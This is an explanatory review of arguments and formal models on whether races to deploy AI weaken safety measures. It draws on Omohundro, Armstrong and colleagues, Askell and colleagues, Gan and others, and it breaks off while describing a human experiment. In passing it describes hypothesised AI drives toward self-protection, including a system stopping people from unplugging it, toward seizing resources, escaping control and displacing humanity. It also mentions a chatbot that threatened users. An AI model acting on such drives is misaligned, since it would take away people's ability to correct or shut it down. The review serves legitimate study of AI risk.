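# Does Competition to Deploy AI Weaken Its Safety Measures?

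## The two claims and where they come from

An AI race is a contest in which firms or states gain from developing or deploying artificial intelligence before their rivals. The gain may be customers, investment or a military advantage. Since the early 2010s, researchers have argued that such contests make AI systems less safe. This argument is usually presented as a single claim, but it contains two: that rivals hurry, and that safety suffers as a result.

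The first claim is that competition between firms and between governments leads them to adopt AI before adequate safety measures exist. A safety measure is anything people do to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe, such as testing the system before release, training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output, monitoring it in use or limiting what customers may do with it.

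The second claim is that safety measures which developers build separately for each use protect less well than measures that hold across uses. Engineers design and test a domain-specific safety measure, such as a filter against questions about nerve agents, for one use or one kind of harm. They intend a general safety measure to hold across uses, including uses nobody tested. Training a model to be honest on every subject would be an attempt at one. The distinction hardly matters for a chess program, but it is important for a general-purpose model, which people can use for many tasks without rebuilding it. It is therefore also important for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

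Either claim can be true without the other. Competition might halve the time developers spend on testing even if domain-specific measures were as good as general ones. A monopolist with ten years to spare might still find that fifty filters, each effective on its own subject, leave gaps that one general measure would have closed.

The proposed link between the two claims is that a developer short of time fixes the hazard blocking the next release and leaves the general problem alone. Suppose testers find, a week before launch, that a model will explain how to make a toxin if the user poses as a doctor. Developers can build a filter for toxins in days, but finding out why a false story changes the model's behaviour, on toxins and on everything else, is open-ended research. If the link holds, a race both shrinks the safety effort and steers what remains towards the weaker type of measure. But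 this is a conjecture about how engineers set priorities, and the opposite is conceivable. A company that sells one model for a thousand uses could find that one general measure takes less work than a thousand specific ones, and haste would then favour the general one.

### Omohundro's argument from speed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the first claim. He presented it in a keynote talk in Oxford, which he describes in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012). He then posted parts of the preprint on his website and published the paper in a journal as *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014).

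The argument starts with speed. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Autonomous systems are imminent* that most systems of the day behaved in pre-programmed ways, and that a person was involved whenever they did something new. People are too slow for high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter, so firms have a reason to remove them. Omohundro thought the pressure was strongest in war, and pointed to missile defence, cyber attack and drones. He cited a 2010 US Air Force report that predicted humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems by 2030, and a 2011 Defense Department document that named full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground-based weapons. He also expected "automated business arms races", because an autonomous system is cheap to copy, while a system that depends on people needs more of them with every copy.

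The claim that competition leads to hasty deployment goes further than the claim that it favors fast systems. Omohundro made the stronger claim most openly in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that the pressure of arms races "may lead to faster deployment than would be otherwise desirable". The "may" is fair, because his examples show that armies and traders want speed, but none of them documents a developer who cut safety work to be first.

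"Arms race" is a loose term here. Omohundro's slides for a later talk apply it to attack and defence in war, computer security, business and investment. Scholars of international relations tend to define it more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) sets out Wallace's definition, under which defence spending must grow by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5. AI may well not meet that definition. Luisa Rodriguez summarises a podcast interview in which her guest puts AI at roughly 1 percent of the US Department of Defense's budget and calls the rivalry with China an "adoption competition". An AI race in the wider sense requires only that being early brings an advantage.

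Omohundro puts so much weight on haste because he thinks powerful autonomous systems are harmful by default. He reasons that designers of any important system will want it to weigh costs and benefits consistently. The controller of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, has to decide whether to use two $50,000 interceptors on a rocket that will probably land in an empty field. Economists represent such weighing with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a rational system picks the action whose expected number is highest. Almost any utility function gives a system reasons to act harmfully. A robot that values only winning at chess can't win once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It would also win more with more computing power and money, and nothing in its goal counts against stealing them. Omohundro calls such tendencies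 towards self-protection, resources, replication and efficiency "drives", and expects them in any capable system unless its designers take care to counter them.

His remedy is mathematical proof. Engineers would write a formal model of the hardware and the programming environment, then prove inside that model that a program runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions and improves itself only in ways that preserve these limits. He admits that a proof is only as reliable as the model it rests on, and that for machines acting in the physical world the best available guarantee is a tight bound on the probability of failure. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) proposes building such systems in stages. People would use early systems, provably safe and severely limited, to model human values and to construct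 safety proofs for less limited successors, and so on. The paper compares this to the way ancient builders used a wooden form to support a stone arch until it could stand by itself.

Each of those stages takes time. Omohundro also concedes that a system without safety limits can use its resources more efficiently, so a safe system needs more resources to keep up. The plan's safety measures therefore delay a system and lower its performance, the two disadvantages that most hurt a developer competing to deploy.

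Omohundro makes the first claim but not the second, and his remedy does not fit the second neatly. The limits he wants to prove are general in that they apply to a system whatever its goal, but the proof covers only the restricted setting that engineers have modelled. The comparison between measures made separately for each use and measures that hold across uses came from others, including Rob Bensinger in a 2014 essay.

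### Why limited systems do not stay limited

The scaffolding plan works only if people keep the early systems limited. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) give reasons to doubt that they would in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals. The survey covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They treat scaffolding as related to "Oracle AI", a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions. They argue that an Oracle's owners would be tempted to let it act on its own, because it would be more useful to them that way.

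The release can happen in steps that each benefit whoever takes them, without any single reckless decision. A trading program earns more if it is faster and draws on more kinds of knowledge, but both improvements make it harder for a human to check its trades. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the US military wanted to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can interfere. Some missile defence systems already gave the supervisor only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Once opponents have automated too, a commander or a trader "might have little choice" but to hand over more control. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect this wherever the stakes are high, there are adversaries, and action must be quick.

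People can also give up control without changing any rule. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a worry that, as doctors come to trust APACHE, an expert system that advised them, acting on its recommendations may become routine and disagreeing with it may become hard. An official who follows a machine's advice exactly also has a good defence if things go wrong.

This is a real addition to Omohundro. A human check is itself a safety measure, and here it disappears because it is slow, without anybody moving money out of a safety budget. It follows, as Sotala and Yampolskiy note, that universal adoption of outside constraints on AGI is unlikely, since the constraints make the system less useful. They also pass on a point from the writer Miller about numbers. The more developers there are, the more risk each will accept, because each reasons that somebody else might take the same risk first. (The first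 formal model of an AI race, from the same period, put similar reasoning into equations.)

They see making the measure cheap as one way to reduce the pressure. Ready-made software for confining an AI might reach projects that had never planned to invest in security, though it might also let a team feel it had done its duty after doing very little. They say less about the second claim. They leave out most work on the ethics of military machines because it deals with the "constrained special case" of safety on the battlefield, and they hold that AGI will need more robust solutions than narrow systems do. That is a judgement about which problem is harder, and they don't test whether battlefield measures would work for AGI.

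### A military race, a corporate race and an evolutionary process

By 2023 the argument had reached a wider audience. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational accidents and AI systems that escape control. They call the cause of the race structural because competition can push everyone into deploying AI unsafely even though this serves nobody's interest.

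In the military race, the first pressure is again speed, since AI makes combat faster and faster combat requires more AI. The second is fear of defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who believe that building more autonomous weapons carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, which could cause human extinction, and that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Let E be the loss they attach to extinction and D the loss they attach to defeat, and assume for simplicity that losing control means extinction and that going ahead rules out defeat. The expected loss is then 0.10 × E from going ahead and 0.99 × D from holding back, so the leaders go ahead whenever they think defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If both sides reason this way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or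 19 percent, and neither side has gained on the other.

Most of the people who bear that 19 percent have no part in the decision. The danger that one racer's speed creates for others is called a hazard externality. The percentages are invented. They show that a rational leader could make the choice, but not whether any government has ever faced odds like these.

In the corporate race, companies are rewarded for reaching the market first, even where a later product would be safer, and a developer who follows rigorous procedures risks falling behind one who doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announcing "A race starts today" at the launch of the company's AI search engine in February 2023, and an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.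 Within weeks, the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite disasters in car-making, aviation and the chemical industry. These cases were picked because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often competition makes products safer.

The evolutionary process is slower, and nobody directs it. Natural selection among AI systems may favour selfish traits, and AI systems could eventually displace humanity because of their advantages over people. Sotala and Yampolskiy had raised a version of this argument, suggesting that among many competing AGIs, those least burdened with goals such as respect for human values might prevail. Evolutionary pressure is the most speculative of the three pressures and the hardest to check against events so far.

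Hendrycks and colleagues recommend countering all three with safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Regulation and coordination can impose the same rules, limits or duties on every competitor at once, so that nobody falls behind by obeying them.

### The causal chain

Behind the first claim, then, stands a chain of four links. Each could break.

1. **Being first pays.** It may not, if customers shun unsafe products or if latecomers can copy the leader cheaply.
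2. **Racers move resources from safety to speed.** The resources are staff, computing power and above all weeks before release. A fast-growing company can spend more on safety every year and still leave its testers less time per product.
3. **Safety measures become weaker.** Usually less time means less testing, but a team with better tools may learn more in a week than it used to learn in a month.
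4. **More harm follows.** How much depends on what the system can do and who uses it. A weak measure on a harmless product costs nobody anything.

The loss of human checks that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe does not involve the second link. The second claim applies to the third link, where it matters both which type of safety measure survives the rush to deploy and how much of it survives.

That third link needs a yardstick. The quality of a safety measure is how far it reduces harm, and nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on the harm that would have occurred without the measure. Some aspects of it do leave traces:

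| Aspect | What an observer can look for |
|---|---|
| Time | How long testers had between the finished system and its release, and whether they had the finished system at all |
| Staff | How many people work on safety, with what skills, and as what share of the whole |
| Coverage | Which uses, users and kinds of harm the measure takes in |
| Independence | Whether the testers work for the developer, who pays them, and who decides what they may publish |
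| Binding force | Whether a bad result stops a release or managers can overrule it |

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The aspect to watch in a framework is how firmly it binds the developer. None of the five aspects guarantees protection, since even a long, independent test can measure the wrong thing.

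Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the argument. A mathematical model can show which assumptions make racers cut safety and which reverse the result, but not whether those assumptions fit any real company. Experiments with people can show whether players give up safety for a prize, though the players risk small sums and endanger nobody. Studies of other industries measure how competition affected real accidents and quality, but those markets may work differently from AI. Experiments on AI models can test whether a safety measure holds outside the setting it was made for, which bears on the second claim but not on racing. Company records, and the records of military test and evaluation (the formal process for checking that a system works and is safe before and after forces field it), can show what people tested, for how long, and what they then released. These records seldom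 show why, and the organisations that write them have an interest in how the records make them look.

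## What mathematical models of races predict

### Two teams and the gap between them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds an AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

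A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by skimping enough to make up the gap in capability, which means setting its own safety below s − gap. Its expected value from winning is then just under s − gap, since it gets 1 if its AI works and 0 if it doesn't. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower expects s × (1 − e). So the follower stays behind as long as

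s × (1 − e) ≥ s − gap, which simplifies to s ≤ gap / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses gap / e, or 1 where that fraction is above 1. This is the rule that Armstrong and colleagues give. (Less safe outcomes can be stable too, but only if the follower threatens to win on terms that it would like less than losing.)

With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises safety to 0.6 and lowers the probability of disaster to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader takes every precaution. If the gap shrinks to 0.1 at full enmity, the probability of disaster rises to 0.9. The follower loses in all of these cases, but its willingness to win recklessly is enough to lower the leader's safety, and this effect grows as the gap shrinks.

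### More teams and more knowledge

For larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and skimping gains little. When µ is close to 0, skimping decides everything and teams take no precautions at all. For µ = 2 and full enmity, their model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
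|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra competitors raise the danger in every row. The reason is easiest to see when teams have no information, so each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, it loses d/n on average, because the added risk matters only if it wins. The cut also raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and it gains s × e from taking a win from a rival, for an average gain of d × s × e/µ. The loss and gain balance at s = µ/(n × e), so once safety has dropped below 1, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

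Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot. When teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, only the weak ones skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. Teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that learns of a close rival has a reason to drop precautions. Whether it is safer for each team to know only about itself or for every team to know everything depends on the circumstances. When enmity and µ are both low, the second can be safer.

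*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces the warning about knowledge to two extreme assumptions: the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner's system can do harm. The paper models two competitors and includes luck. A "decisiveness" setting controls how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning, and the 2013 model corresponds to infinite decisiveness.

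If capabilities are revealed, rivals may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners, or that they are close and cut more. In highly decisive races, the second effect is larger, so public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In moderately decisive races, most pairs of rivals are far enough apart to feel less pressure, so public knowledge makes the race safer. Emery and colleagues also find that risk grows as more of the total safety depends on the eventual loser, because losers tend to be weak competitors who skimp on safety and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

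This correction is substantial. Progress in AI depends on computing power, algorithms and luck, so no single measure of who is ahead could determine who wins a real race, and the safety argument for secrecy looks weak. The finding that close, bitter races are dangerous still holds after the correction.

### Why firms might be careful anyway

In these models, avoiding disaster is the only reward for safety, but real firms have other reasons to make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, starts from the ordinary ones: customers pay less for dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. A company that was sure of being first would invest in safety up to the level those incentives justified.

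Competition weakens these incentives because a careful firm risks falling behind. Askell and colleagues think firms could keep cutting safety in response to one another until winning is barely worthwhile. The firms would then be in roughly the same competitive positions as if they had all been careful, but with riskier products. Economists call this a collective action problem because every firm would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting.

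Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make firms more likely to cooperate: high trust in one another, a large shared gain from cooperating, little to lose if they cooperate and a rival defects, little to gain from defecting when a rival cooperates, and a large shared loss if everyone defects.

An invented example shows how the conditions work. Each of two firms gets 10 if both are careful and 5 if both cut corners. A firm that cuts corners alone gets 9, and a firm that is careful alone gets 2. If a firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 10p + 2(1 − p) from being careful and 9p + 5(1 − p) from cutting corners. Being careful is the better choice when p is above 0.75. Trust is the p, and each of the other conditions changes one of the payoffs: the shared gain raises the 10, low exposure raises the 2, low advantage lowers the 9, and a shared loss lowers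 the 5. Each of these changes lowers the trust that firms need. But if the 9 becomes a 12, a firm gets more from cutting corners alone than from both being careful, so cutting corners is the better choice in a single round however much the firms trust each other.

They therefore suggest that firms work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to oversight, correct false beliefs about how AI development works, and reward those who keep to safety standards. Firms that cooperate on safety could still compete on everything else.

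### The number of firms and the price of computing power

A government could also change the race by influencing how many firms take part or what resources they have. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) that covers both. In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and being first is enormously valuable. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause harm.

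Firms may even keep racing when they expect the outcome to be bad for them, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and its rivals alone will cause one with probability 0.50. Staying out is worth −5. If the firm joins, the probability rises to 0.55, but the firm also has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 6 if there is no catastrophe. Joining is worth −0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 / 3 = −4.6. So the firm races, although it would much prefer that nobody did. Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about, since a rule for the whole industry would relieve the pressure on each of them.

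Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also doubt that restricting resources always helps. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can raise safety, because they can put resources into both precautions and speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also lead private competitors to be more cautious.

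Whether cheaper resources make AI safer depends on how developers use them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the price of compute, the computing power used to build AI. Each developer divides its compute between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which raises the odds against a disaster. Multiplying performance compute by c multiplies performance by c^β, and multiplying safety compute by c multiplies the odds against a disaster by c^α. A third parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

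Suppose compute gets cheaper and every developer doubles both kinds of spending. This multiplies the odds against a disaster by 2^(α − θ × β). If α and β are both 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 1.19 when θ is 0.5 and by 0.71 when θ is 2. The odds don't change when θ = α / β, which is 1 in this example. Among identical developers, cheaper compute therefore lowers safety when θ is above α / β, because the added danger of better systems outgrows the return on safety spending, and raises safety when θ is below it.

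Helping one developer does not always improve safety. A large enough subsidy leaves rivals unable to compete, and the favoured developer can then reduce the chance of disaster as far as it chooses. But if a government gives a smaller subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and overall safety may fall. When better performance makes safety much harder, Jensen and colleagues find it better to help the more productive developer than the weaker one, because a wider lead relieves the pressure on the leader, as in the 2013 model.

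Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model numerically at many chosen parameter values, and they do not claim to have proved them. They also admit that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. Much of this depends on the value of θ, which nobody knows.

### When danger slows racers down

Firms in the models above choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while watching each other. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any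 time, and the risk may grow with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does.

If both firms start at the threshold, they can pace, advancing together at speed g without risk, or race at speed 1. Racing makes capability grow faster by 1 − g, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). If the hazard is lower than this increase in profit growth, both firms prefer racing forever to pacing forever, and pacing can't last.

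A leader whose rival never slows down faces a different sum. If the leader drops back to the safe speed, it gives up (1 − g) × α, because its rival keeps gaining on it. It will do so anyway if the hazard is higher than that. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race. Above 1 they can pace, and a race at full speed from every position is no longer an equilibrium. (Fudenberg and Koh turn a hazard that grows with distance into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.)

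Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which both firms would be better off pacing. But against a rival that always races, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

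In this model, high danger restrains firms, contrary to the common intuition that the most dangerous technologies produce the worst races. But the firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster, so a danger that the public would find intolerable can still be too low to restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also counted the losses of others.

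Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly races throughout the lag builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable only when the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators inside the companies to track capabilities before deployment.

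This is compatible with the 2013 warning about knowledge because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and choose their level of safety only once, so they can react only by skimping on it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can punish one that cheats. Companies that release one AI model after another are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

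Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't spend anything on safety, since the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do. The model can therefore show only whether a race makes firms hurry, not whether it also diverts money and staff from safety work.

### How much faster a race might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the haste and how much each cause contributes to it. The paper models a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and compute doubles every six months. A lab that puts half its compute into capability research completes the period in 18 months, and if all three do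 so, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, and presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

Delay helps in this scenario because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. Delay also does some harm, because it lengthens exposure to dangerous systems. Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. This value falls as the labs slow down, and they stop slowing down when it reaches their hurdle, Gan's term for the smallest hazard reduction for which they would accept another month of delay.

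Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. The labs then arrive at the same time, and one of them wins the commercial prize whenever that happens. Delay costs them only the discount on later income, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab faces a higher hurdle for two reasons.

The hazard externality is one factor that raises the hurdle, meaning the hazard reduction a lab requires before it accepts a month of delay. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, so it requires three times as large a reduction, which adds 0.50 points to the hurdle.

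The contest for the prize adds far more. The prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. With N labs, a discount rate r, a contest sensitivity κ and a prize share π, the whole hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month,

of which the contest supplies 7.5. Gan then removes the forces one at a time:

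| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The race and the common rule differ by 69 percentage points. The share of that gap due to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 points, or 91 percent of the gap. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent to the contest and 35 percent to the externality. No single share is correct, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three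 times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize.

When one lab slows down alone, most of the benefit of a joint slowdown is lost. If it adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of the one achieved when the same restriction binds all three labs. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, too, a credible promise by one firm to go slower leads competitors to slow down. Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what a lab has at stake, but speed up if it is small.

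The best rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months also falls far short of the headline result, giving a 30-month takeoff and a 47 percent probability of catastrophe. The headline result's 69-month takeoff requires labs to stop almost all capability research for years, and Gan's model does not cover how anyone would enforce that.

### What the assumed inputs do to the figures

Gan did not measure how sensitive the contest is to a head start. The paper assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then picks the sensitivity that makes this choice an equilibrium. Since discounting and the hazard externality together justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent a month, the contest has to supply the rest. So its large share of the hurdle is mostly a consequence of the assumed speed. Changing one input while leaving the fitted sensitivity alone, except in the first two rows,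 shows how much the race can vary:

| Change | Length of takeoff in a race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest half as sensitive to a head start | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest twice as sensitive | 15 months | 81% |
| Two labs instead of three | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs instead of three | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for different numbers of labs are based on the assumption that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still increases in every case that Gan computed, from one lab to five.

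The assumed level of danger matters most. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers that probability to 3.8 percent, so the difference between racing and coordinating shrinks to 21 percentage points. The contest's share of that difference falls to 69 percent if Gan removes the contest before the hazard externality, and to 20 percent if Gan removes it after. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause.

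If the risk from full-speed development is below about 11.8 percent, no contest sensitivity fits the assumed speed, because discounting and the externality alone would push the labs to go faster than that. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. The survey questions weren't about a full-speed takeoff, where the danger should be greater, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a reader who thinks the full-speed risk is in that range can't use Gan's split between the causes.

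Changing the length of the takeoff affects the results less. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. If it lasts less than about 13 months, the fit fails again, because a lab facing such a short and dangerous period gains more by getting through it quickly. In that case, all three labs put as much compute into research as the model allows if the sensitivity is held at its original value.

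The direction of these results is therefore more robust than their size. In Gan's main scenario and both variants, competing labs move faster than a common rule would allow, and a rule that binds every lab achieves much more than one lab's restraint. The figures of 18 and 69 months come from a scenario in which the labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe and respond to it rationally.

### Three assumptions

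The claim that racing weakens safety usually rests on three assumptions: safety and speed draw on the same budget, buyers do not pay for safety, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. The 2013 model is simple enough to show what happens when each assumption is removed.

In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by k units instead, the follower has to give up gap / k in safety to overtake, and the same steps as before lead to a safety level of gap / (k × e) for the leader. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 0.7 when k is 1, 0.4 when k is 0.5, and zero when k is 0.3 or below. Halving k reduces the risk as much as halving the enmity between the teams. Jensen and colleagues also allow for the possibility that better performance makes a system easier to keep safe. In that case, developers face little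 or no conflict between performance and safety, and they maintain high safety even when they are closely matched.

But a race can be dangerous even when safety has its own budget. In Gan's model, labs can't divert the fixed share of compute reserved for safety, yet they still reach each level of capability before safety knowledge has caught up. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs offset part of the gain by moving 75 percent of their compute into capability research. Under a common rule, the same safety share would lower the probability to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed.

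Haste is dangerous in Gan's scenario because safety knowledge takes time to build. If the labs learned nothing about safety as the months passed, delay would only prolong their exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The prediction that racing labs arrive unprepared therefore depends only on safety knowledge taking time to build, while the prediction that they spend less on safety requires the shared budget.

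Buyers who care about safety change the same term in the equation. If they reward each unit of safety with b units of score, that unit lowers a team's score by 1 − b instead of 1. At b = 0.5, the probability of disaster in the example drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and at b = 0.7 it reaches zero. If b is greater than 1, every precaution raises a team's score, and competition increases safety. Self-driving cars may be such a case, since Jensen and colleagues think consumers are unlikely to buy one unless it both performs well and drives safely.

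Askell and colleagues ask why a race to the bottom on safety has not happened in every industry where speed is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established firms bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect those pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers can't judge a complex model's safety before something goes wrong, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The damage from a very large disaster could also exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. So competition probably strengthens safety measures against faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, but weakens them against hazards that fall on everyone.

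Of the models' assumptions, economists have most reason to question the prize for coming first. Askell and colleagues note that a latecomer can use the leader's research, learn what the market wants and wait until the rules are clear. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first, and say their own paper analyzes the pessimistic scenarios in which a first mover does gain at least moderately. If the prize hardly matters, enmity (e) in the 2013 model is close to zero. The leader's safety, gap / e, then reaches its maximum for all but the smallest gaps, so the race does almost no harm.

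Removing the prize for speed helps less in Gan's scenario. The probability of catastrophe falls to 12 percent, still twice what it would be under a common rule, because each lab continues to ignore the danger to the others. Removing the prize also helps less when the danger is smaller. If full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, labs without a prize still put 5.2 percent of their compute into capability research, more than seven times the share that a common rule would set, and the probability falls only to about 10 percent. If full speed carries a probability below 11.8 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize.

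## What people did in an experimental race

In the race models, competitors' choices follow from assumptions about what they want. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recorded the choices people made in an experimental race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy".

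### The rules

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earns a player more points in that round, whatever the other player chooses. If both choose Safe, they earn 1 point each, and if both choose Unsafe, they earn 2 each. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. When it ends, the player with the most steps wins 100 points, worth £2, or the players split the prize if they are tied.

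The downside of choosing Unsafe is the risk of a setback, which wipes out everything a player has earned in the race. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback. Their risk is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Here is an invented five-round race with a cap of 60 percent:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Points earned (Ana, Ben) | Steps so far (Ana, Ben) |
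|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.5, 1 |
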